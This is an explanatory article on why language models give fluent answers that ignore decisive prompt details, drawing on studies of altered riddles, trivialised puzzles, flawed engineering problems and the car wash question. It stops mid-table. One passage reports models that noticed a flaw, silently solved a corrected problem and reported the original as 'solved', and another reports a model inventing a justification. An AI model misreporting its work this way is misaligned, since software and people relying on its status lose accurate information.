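# Plausible continuation and faithful reading: how language models can answer fluently without using what the prompt says

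## What is the difference between continuing a prompt and reading it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, the question, and any documents or images. The answer is a continuation of that prompt. This usually works well, but a continuation can fit the kind of prompt the user wrote without fitting that particular prompt. For example, when the correct answer to a familiar-looking question depends on an unusual detail, the model can give a fluent, relevant-looking reply that would have been much the same if the detail were different or missing.

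A plausible continuation is text that fits what usually follows similar prompts, whether or not it fits this one. Faithful reading means that the answer changes when a change to the prompt should affect it, and otherwise stays the same. "Reading" here describes only how the output depends on the input, and doesn't imply experience or understanding.

### One token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly take one token each, while words in other languages take more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title.

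Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. In the textbook's illustration the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. A program draws one token from this distribution (or simply takes the likeliest), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the longer text through the network again. With "all" in place, "the" now gets 0.77. The loop goes on until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

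P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This procedure has no separate step in which the model first reads the question. The model's early words also become part of the text that its later words depend on, so a reply that starts on the wrong subject may stay on it.

Continuing a prompt can produce an answer because training text contains many questions followed by their answers. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the most likely next word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". Developers call this first and longest phase of training pretraining, and the resulting network a base model. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models that show what a base model does when a request is not obviously the first half of a question and answer. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old,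 the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are fine as continuations, but neither answers the request.

Developers fix this with further training. In instruction tuning, they show the model tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses. The model still learns to predict tokens, but only the response tokens count towards the training loss. In preference alignment, they take pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjust the model towards the one that people or another model preferred. Finally, they give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and logic, and reward it for getting them right. This last stage produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

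After this training, the model does answer the question, but it may not address every detail the user gave, because the training signal applies to the response and nobody marks which words of the prompt the response used. The signal can also be imprecise. In one of the textbook's preference pairs, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, a response claiming that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies was preferred because the alternative was just "Yes".

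### But the model processes the whole prompt

The difference matters even though the network takes in every token of the prompt each time it computes a probability, unless some of the input was lost before reaching it. A calculation can include a number and hardly respond to it. For example, a house-price formula may include the colour of the front door but give it a weight close to zero.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, lists of letters to count. For a list of 30 letters it answered 30. For a list of 29 it also answered 30. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put the accuracy at 97% when the right answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. All 29 letters went through the network, and the answer was mostly the one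 that a longer list would have got. (Why training on text prediction should have this effect is the subject of "How does learning to predict text produce these shortcuts?")

### Changing a detail to see what happens

The sensible way to test whether a model read part of a prompt is to change that part. A decisive detail is a part of the prompt that the correct answer depends on. Two prompts that differ in one decisive detail, and therefore have different correct answers, form a minimal pair. A model that reads the detail faithfully answers both prompts correctly.

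The mechanics benchmark in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) includes a pair of problems that differ only in one gauge reading. In both, a beam lies on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down, and the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. In the consistent version, a gauge at that end shows 3.49 mm upwards. In the flawed version, it shows 2.84 mm downwards, which is impossible with the stated loads and bed. Each reply has to end with a status, and the correct one is "solved" for the consistent version and "cannot solve" for the flawed one.

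Testing only one prompt of the pair is not enough, because a model can be right for reasons unrelated to the detail. Among the 14 models that Yang and Wang tested, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of 30 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 sound ones, each time citing only the difficulty of doing the sums by hand. A model can also answer correctly from memory. If a user supplies an encyclopaedia article and asks a question that the model could answer without it, a correct answer is not evidence that the model used the article. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of how models use supplied text, therefore includes passages in which the researchers have replaced the correct answer with a different one of the same format, to show whether the model's answer follows the passage.

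The test is only as good as the decision about which details should affect the answer. A solver can determine this for a mechanics problem, but a request for a letter takes judgement, though often not much.

### Influence and decisive use

Changing a detail in the prompt can shift the probabilities of the possible answers without changing the answer the model gives. Such a detail has influence but is not decisive. The example below, including its numbers, is invented.

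A user asks a model to write a complaint to a shop because a parcel came a week early, while the house was empty, and sat in the rain. The model writes a courteous letter complaining of late delivery. Suppose someone runs the model thousands of times on this prompt and on a version in which the parcel came a week late. The letters complain of late delivery 98% of the time when the user writes "late", and still do 70% of the time when the user writes "early".

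The word "early" lowered the chance of a "late" letter from 98% to 70%. The odds fell from 49 to 1 down to 7 to 3, a factor of 21, but they would have had to fall by a factor of 49 to make the two letters equally likely. The word had to overcome the model's prior, meaning what the model would expect from its training before it takes the particulars of this prompt into account. In this invented world, nearly all complaints about parcel timing concern lateness. If the software always picks the likelier letter, every user who writes "early" gets the wrong one, and nobody could tell from the letters that the word had any effect. If it samples, three in ten of these users get the letter they asked for and may well conclude that the model reads perfectly.

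A model's answer may depend on a single token, such as the one after "I am writing to complain about the". Jurafsky and Martin describe sentiment classification this way. The model is given the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", and the answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability as the next word, no matter how much the other's probability has risen.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example in which a model must choose between answers 0 and 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. Since the higher score wins, the model outputs 0 every time, but anyone who can see the scores can always work out the correct answer. Converted to probabilities with softmax, the scores give answer 0 an 88% chance when 0 is correct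 and a 73% chance when 1 is correct.

Influence is also weak evidence that a model is reading the prompt faithfully, because words that should not matter can influence the output too. In an experiment in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a sentence about Japan comes before the words "Greece is located in". If the sentence places Japan in Asia, "Asia" becomes slightly more likely as the continuation for Greece. If it places Japan in Africa, the increase for "Africa" is a good deal larger. Such effects can also change a model's answers. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a false statement to the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 79.4% to 22.4% on one dataset. Accuracy also fell when the added statement was true, and even when it was the model's own earlier answer. Those drops can't be explained by the model believing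 a false statement about the subject of the question, which would arguably count as faithful reading.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted one word at a time from a model's context and measured how the next-token distribution changed. In their opening example, deleting "and" lowers the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, and "significant", at 12.1%, replaces it as the most likely next word. They call a word whose removal changes the top choice a pivot word. A pivot word may not change the answer, since a sentence can continue with either "complete" or "significant" and reach the same answer. Sensitivity to "and" is also not what we usually mean by careful reading, which depends on whether the relevant details change the answer in the right direction.

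### Four ways for input to go unread

The simplest reason is that the input never reached the model. An upload fails, or the software trims a long document to fit, and the model answers anyway. Researchers use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied ("Can a model describe an input it never received?" covers these cases). In the parcel example, the app might have dropped everything after the first sentence. The model then couldn't have used the word "early", though it could have asked what the complaint was about.

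A model can also receive input that has little effect on its output. The parcel example with 97% in place of 70% is such a case. Longer prompts seem to make the problem worse. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) describes models that struggle to use information from the middle or end of long prompts.

In an override, which is more puzzling, the model registers a detail, sometimes restates it correctly, and then answers as if it were not there. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, collected examples by adding unusual conditions to puzzles and competition problems. One example changes the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers by making the pair of rabbits "permanently infertile", so the correct answer is that the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, took the infertility to be temporary, and computed the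 usual sequence. (More cases are in "What do models answer when a familiar puzzle has been changed?") Yang and Wang found overrides in Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In eight of the flawed problems that it failed to reject, the reply stated the flaw, and five of those eight replies went on to give numbers for the impossible state, such as the moment left in a beam under a load that would already have made it collapse.

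Researchers also look for registered details inside the network with a probe, a small separate classifier that they train to recover a piece of information from the model's internal activity. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models six pairings of a name with a task, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the names. By the end of its training, the small open model Pythia-1.4B got 272 of 400 such questions wrong, and the probe recovered the right task on 225 of those 272. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, reports that three of six models showed a similar gap between what they represented of a sender's intention and what they acted on. These results are easy to overinterpret, because the probe is not how the model itself gets from internal activity to an answer. When Ravulapalli and Chadha compared decoders on a question wording absent from the decoders' training, the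 internal state gave no detectable advantage over the model's output scores on late errors. The information may have reached the scores and been outweighed there, as in their miniature example. The evidence that a model overrode a detail is stronger when the reply itself restates the detail.

Finally, the model may take the detail for a mistake and correct it. Jang and colleagues call this "Input Distrust". In their example, a puzzle came with an explicit notice that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A model treated the notice as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The rabbit example is close to this too, and there is no sharp line between correcting a detail and overriding it.

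People rightly correct each other's slips all the time. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) sets out the standard account, in which a listener treats speech as a noisy channel. The probability that a speaker meant m, given the utterance u, is proportional to the probability of saying u when one means m, multiplied by the probability of meaning m. In the parcel example, again with invented figures, 990 of every 1,000 people who complain about delivery times mean late and 10 mean early. If one in 500 of those who mean late types "early" by mistake, there are about two slips for every ten genuine complaints about early delivery, so the literal reading is five times as likely. The two readings would be equally likely only if about one in a hundred made the slip. This user also mentioned an empty house and a week of rain, which are unlikely to be typing mistakes and make the literal reading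 more probable still.

A model needs to announce even a reasonable correction to a problem. In the first round of Yang and Wang's tests, three recent Anthropic models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) between them failed to reject 12 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected problem, usually by ignoring the contradictory gauge reading, and reported the original as "solved". Six of the 11 mentioned the correction in the field meant for reasons, and five mentioned it only in the running text. These replies serve an engineer who reads them in full fairly well, but software that reads only the status would treat the original problem as solved.

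### Failures of another kind

A wrong answer may come from ignorance or lack of skill. A model that lacks knowledge of consumer law can read a request for a letter about an early parcel correctly and still write a poor letter. The usual control is the consistent twin, a sound version of the flawed problem. If the model solves the sound version, it has the skill, so something else must explain a failure on the flawed one. Greater skill doesn't guarantee more faithful reading. On a separate set of 25 sound problems in Yang and Wang's benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. The control can also mislead, as GPT-4's letter-counting shows. A model that answers 30 for every list will be right about a list of 30, so a correct answer shows skill only where the model's usual answer would have been wrong.

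A model can also read the detail and reason badly about it. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 cited the downward gauge reading on the beam and declared that it "directly confirms the left end remains in contact", although the calculation showed that end lifting. Yang and Wang classed 14 of its 30 flawed problems as cases where it ran the revealing check but drew the wrong conclusion. Jang and colleagues try to screen out misread conditions by counting only the attempts whose opening paragraphs show, in another model's judgement, that the conditions have registered. Their score is the share of those attempts that end in the right answer. A low score could still mean either that the model overrode the conditions or that it made a mistake later.

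Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that the reasons a model states are the ones that actually led to its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures this for models' explanations, also by editing one piece of information in a question at a time. When Jiang and colleagues asked models whether deleting a pivot word would change the next word, the models wrongly denied it in 31% to 80% of cases for two Qwen models and in 11% to 46% for two Gemma models, depending on the dataset. A model could write the right letter about the early parcel and then give a made-up account of how it chose its words, or it could write the wrong letter and truthfully explain that it had assumed the parcel was late because that is what most people complain about.

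## What do models answer when a familiar puzzle has been changed?

Models often give the answer to the original puzzle. The clearest evidence comes from well-known puzzles with a few words changed so that the usual answer is wrong.

In one river-crossing puzzle, four people with 20 kg of supplies must cross in a boat that can carry 100 kg, using as few crossings as possible. Alex weighs 90 kg, Brook 80 kg, Chris 60 kg and Dusty 40 kg. Only Chris and Dusty can share the boat, so they have to keep bringing it back for the others, and the group needs at least nine crossings. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, raised the boat's limit to 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg in total, so everyone can cross at once.

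Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that they need five crossings. It correctly added the weights to 290 kg and stated that this was within the limit, but then wrote that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg". This is an override, and an odd one, because five is the wrong answer to the original puzzle too. The idea that the boat has to go back and forth carried over from the original, but the new limit did have some influence on the plan. After Chris and Dusty cross and Dusty returns, Alex and Brook cross together at 170 kg, which would have been too much for the old boat.

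A model may give a river-crossing plan even when nobody wants to cross a river. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. In *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*, a post on the Global Nerdy blog, the blogger told ChatGPT 5 about a planned riverside picnic with a goat and a cabbage, where a wolf had just arrived, and asked what to do. The prompt didn't mention a boat. ChatGPT identified the "classic" puzzle and replied with a ferrying schedule. It did the same when the blogger replaced the cabbage with a chicken Caesar salad, and when the blogger used a veggie burrito instead and ChatGPT spent 17 seconds in "Thinking" mode.

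In the usual surgeon riddle, as worded for example in *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a father and son are in a traffic accident. The father dies, and the surgeon about to treat the boy cries out that he is "my son". The reader has to explain how this can be, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, wrote a version with no accident and no dead father. In it, an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says that he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. The question is again how this is possible, but nothing needs explaining because the surgeon is the boy's father.

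In a shared conversation, Mistral AI's assistant, Le Chat, answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother and that the riddle highlights gender bias. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different wrong answer in a test reported in Ludditus' *Claude's dirty secrets* (2025), saying that the boy must have two fathers. That answer is consistent with a male surgeon, but it accounts for a second father who exists only in the original riddle. A hint about classic puzzles in the model's standing instructions didn't correct the error.

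These models all answered a neighbouring problem, meaning a more common problem that resembles the one asked but has a different answer. We can't learn how often this happens from anecdotes, since people share the funny failures and not the prompts that worked, so we need sets of matched puzzles to measure it.

### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain answer became the right one. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. They also changed "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) to "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly).

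The Princeton researchers gave all 60 items to nine models ten times each. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and didn't run any model in an extended reasoning mode. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. A person independently graded 240 of them and mostly agreed with Claude's grades. The researchers also invited 100 people to the campus, where each wrote down answers to three real riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

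The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

The models answered as if there were a trick 82.7% of the time on real riddles and 49.7% of the time on altered ones, which had the trick removed. People did so 63.3% and 11.6% of the time. Removing the trick shifted the models towards plain answers, but not far enough. In 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, the mistake was giving a clever answer to a plain question.

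### Remembering the original makes the altered version harder

Riddles are common online, so the originals were probably in the models' training data. Fascendini and colleagues checked by giving each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo).

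The researchers then scored how closely each continuation matched the real text and compared these recall scores with the models' answers. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model that would otherwise solve each version half the time, the success rate would rise to about 59% on the real riddle and fall to about 43% on the altered one.

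The drop on the altered twin is the more informative result. A model that is good at riddles in general, or a riddle that happens to be clearly worded, should push both scores up. It's hard to see why better recall would go with worse answers on the twin unless the remembered answer was getting in the way. This is still a correlation, though, and not a huge one. (Why the remembered answer wins is a matter for "How does learning to predict text produce these shortcuts?")

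| Model | Real riddles, % correct | Altered riddles, % correct | Real riddles recalled almost word for word, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
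| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

The average doesn't show how much the two models at the top of the table differ. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the riddles and did about equally well on the originals, but Gemini got 86.0% of the altered riddles right and Opus only 34.6%. So a model can memorise the original riddle and still answer the altered one correctly. We can't tell from the experiment what Google did differently. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at handling altered riddles, since Opus also did a good deal worse on them than Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model.

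### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, also edited 97 well-known logic and maths puzzles, changing each as little as possible to make the answer obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles". In one classic puzzle, for example, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third goes to every third one and opens it if it's closed or closes it if it's open, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. In the unpuzzle only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open, but Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

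All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79.4% to 17.5%. The score of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Some wrong answers came with invented explanations. One unpuzzle places two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, and asks how many ducks there are. OpenAI's o1 answered three, the correct answer to a similar riddle without a chicken. It said the chicken was really one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

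A right answer doesn't always show that the model read the puzzle. Suppose an island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then they are all maroon. The original puzzle starts with 13, 15 and 17, and the answer is no. The usual proof uses a remainder on division by three that no meeting can change. o1 applied this proof to the new numbers, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and answered yes without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

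Four people checked the models' solutions for leftovers like this one and found them in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. Among those 38 solutions, 22 nearly copied the original solution and ended in a wrong answer. Six ended in the right answer, so a test that checks only final answers would miss them.

But the models may be unable to solve these problems, however easy they look to us. To find out, Malek and colleagues took 64 of the unpuzzles and had models reword them in a new setting with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. A model that can't see that two equal groups can pair off should fail both versions. If it fails only the chameleon version, it has the skill, and the resemblance to the famous puzzle causes the failure.

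All nine models that took this test did better on the reworded versions, by between 5 points (o3) and 19 points (GPT-4o).

| Model | Original, % correct (97 puzzles) | Made trivial, % correct (same 97) | Made trivial, % correct (subset of 64) | Trivial and reworded, % correct (same 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | – | – |
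| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 36 | 48 |

The direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their size, because Malek and colleagues built the set using two rules that make the gap wider than it would be for puzzles picked at random. They told the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try a different edit if the models didn't. They also kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 did better on the rewordings too, without having written any of them, but a rewording that is easy for one model is probably easy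 for others.

Memory of the original puzzle also can't fully explain the errors. GPT-4o still got nearly half of the reworded problems wrong, even though they were meant to be trivial.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) report much the same from 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The highest-scoring model was o3 (59.7%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%) and GPT-4o (29.5%). Five small open models scored between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B). In one of the original puzzles, the solver must choose the safest of three deadly rooms. The answer is the room of lions that haven't eaten in three years, because they must be dead. When a variant changed three years to three days, one model still chose the lions and claimed that lions can't survive that long without food or water.

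### Aren't these just trick questions?

Altered riddles are, in a sense, trick questions, because the person who alters one knows the usual answer and changes the riddle to make that answer wrong. But the trick only works on a reader who remembers the original. For anyone else, the altered version is easier than the original, which is why people did so well on it.

A better objection is that many of the altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. If a friend asked you how a cowboy could ride in on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, you might conclude that they had misremembered the riddle and give the original answer about the horse. That would be a reasonable use of the noisy-channel reasoning described in the previous section.

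Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this objection. Texts that look like riddles nearly always call for a clever answer, so giving one could be a reasonable statistical bet. They reply that, whatever we call this behavior, the models aren't checking whether this question needs a clever answer. This doesn't quite settle the objection, because a careful reader could check, see that the question makes no sense as a riddle, and decide that the user had made a slip. A reply that mentioned the mismatch would be a sign of careful reading, but the instruction to give one definitive answer left little room for that. The researchers set aside replies that hedged between answers, but these and the missing replies together came to only 87 out of 5,400.

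In at least one case, a model did state its correction. A puzzle in the Phantom Recall set has three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that some of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. One model said it was interpreting this as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues list this as a failure, but the phrase is strange, and plenty of people would have read it the same way.

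So some of the errors in these studies are probably defensible corrections of apparent mistakes in the prompt. That doesn't explain the error on the boat puzzle, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the 300 kg limit as stated. It also doesn't explain errors on the puzzle containing "emphatically male", because nobody would type that phrase by accident.

### Some altered riddles have two good answers

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer for each item, which they call strict scoring. Once they saw the responses, they realised that some items had other valid answers. For example, a horse can be called Sunday even if the cowboy leaves on a Monday. They listed these other answers and made the more permissive scoring their main result. All the scores given above use the permissive scoring.

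The researchers switched from strict to permissive scoring after seeing the data. That is normally a bad sign, but here it worked against their own conclusion, because the models' drop from real to altered riddles is larger under strict scoring. The switch changed the human results more. People scored 36.7% on the real riddles under strict scoring and 50.5% under permissive scoring, while their score on the altered riddles only rose from 77.4% to 80.5%.

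A few of the answer keys are debatable. In one altered riddle, a horse is on a 5-metre rope and its food is 3 metres away from it. The key's answer is that the horse can reach the food because 3 is less than 5, but that depends on where the horse is standing. One Phantom Recall item alters a well-known riddle about a dog that crosses a river without getting wet, where the usual answer is that the river was frozen. In the variant, the day is hot and rainy, the dog's fur stays dry, and the question is whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. The intended answer is that the dog is bald. The heat makes ice less likely, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues themselves call the frozen river "another plausible story".

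None of this comes close to closing a 34-point gap, but it's a good reason not to read much into differences of a few points between models.

### People also reuse old solutions

cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of altered puzzles (one has a runaway trolley heading for five people who are already dead), compares the models' mistakes with the Einstellung effect. This is the tendency of people who have learned a routine to keep using it where it doesn't fit.

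The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in the 1940s with water jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure exactly 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people several problems that all worked this way, then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 with a target of 20. The routine still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but it's much easier to fill the 23 jar and pour off 3. Many of the people who had practised the routine kept using it, while most of those who hadn't practised it found the shorter solution. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the routine gives 42. Many of the practised people failed this problem, although 28 − 3 solves it.

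This makes the human scores in the Princeton study harder to interpret. Most participants don't seem to have known the riddles. They solved only about half of the originals, and the researchers excluded eight responses from people who had seen the riddle before. The participants were therefore like Luchins's fresh group, while the models were like his practised one. The participants also had unlimited time, while the models had no extended reasoning. A fairer comparison would use people who know all 30 riddles by heart, and they might well make some of the same mistakes.

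So these results don't show that people read more faithfully than models do. But the finding that models get the altered versions wrong doesn't depend on this weak comparison with people. Those errors would be a problem for someone relying on a model's answer even if everyone made the same ones.

### Do newer models still do this?

The most recent models in these puzzle tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in the Princeton study. The unpuzzle and Phantom Recall results are from older models. In early 2025, cpldcpu wrote that models had been steadily getting better at the altered puzzles, especially since o1 introduced internal reasoning, and reasoning models have some of the best scores on the unpuzzles. ("Do reasoning models read more faithfully?" covers this and ReasoningTrap, the test that Jang and colleagues built for such models.) Without extended reasoning, it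 is less clear that newer models do better. On the altered riddles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.3%, slightly below the older GPT-4.1 at 46.1%.

The problem also gets harder to measure as altered puzzles become public. Fascendini and colleagues have put their riddles online, cpldcpu's collection has been public since 2024, and people have long shared the male-surgeon riddle. A future model may answer these correctly because its training data included the altered versions, which would make them familiar puzzles too, so testing that model would require new alterations.

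Yang and Wang's engineering problems provide some evidence about newer models. The three recent Anthropic models from the previous section rejected most of the flawed problems, and even when they failed to reject one, they stated its flaw.

### A case from medical ethics

Models can make the same mistake on questions that matter more than riddles. SciTechDaily reported on researchers who gave models an altered version of a well-known medical ethics dilemma. In the usual version, a child needs a blood transfusion to survive, the parents refuse it on religious grounds, and the doctors have to decide whether to go ahead anyway. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. The researchers also tried a surgeon riddle in which the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father, and some models answered that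 the surgeon must be his mother.

In the transfusion example, a doctor who followed the advice would be preparing to overrule two people who had already agreed, and most doctors would notice that. A subtler change, such as an unusual allergy in an otherwise standard case, might be easier to miss.

The transfusion dilemma is a textbook case, so it's more like the riddles than it first appears. Most questions people ask a model aren't variations on anything famous, and these experiments can't measure how often a model overlooks a decisive detail in an ordinary question. The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash comes closer to testing that.

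## Why did so many models advise walking to the car wash?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

In the car wash question, the user gives a goal and the model has to work out what the goal requires. Researchers call such an unstated requirement a hidden constraint, and ordinary requests for advice contain many of them. The altered puzzles differ because they are twists on famous puzzles and their prompts state the condition that settles the answer.

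### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

People mostly shared screenshots of wrong answers, which don't show how common the mistake was. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) tested for it more systematically. Wunderlich works for Opper, a start-up that gives customers access to many companies' models, and the post promotes Opper's tools as a partial remedy, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

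Each model received the question with no other instructions, and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. On the first try, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 were wrong every time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other 15 gave mixed answers, including GPT-5, which was right seven times.

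Most of the wrong replies argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. A few recognised that the car might be needed at the wash but still recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose "walk". Opus 4.5 advised the user to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash", although the car would still be at home.

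Some of the right answers came from reasoning no better than that behind the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same two-way choice to 10,000 people for Opper, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better, and GPT-5 did about as well. Wunderlich had expected more people to get it right. The respondents only pressed a button, so we don't know whether the 28.5% who chose "walk" misunderstood the question, read it differently or didn't care.

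### The answer follows the distance

The replies suggest that the short distance drove the answers, but a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested this directly by varying the distance.

They used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read off without sampling answers. After each prompt they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

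s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A score above zero favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1 for walking) to 13.8 (about a million to 1).

The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash, using 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 km, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it's close. In all seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). If the need for the car determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. Needing the car did lower the curve, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model.

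| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m, score | Car wash at 10 m, score | First tested distance that favours driving for coffee | First tested distance that favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
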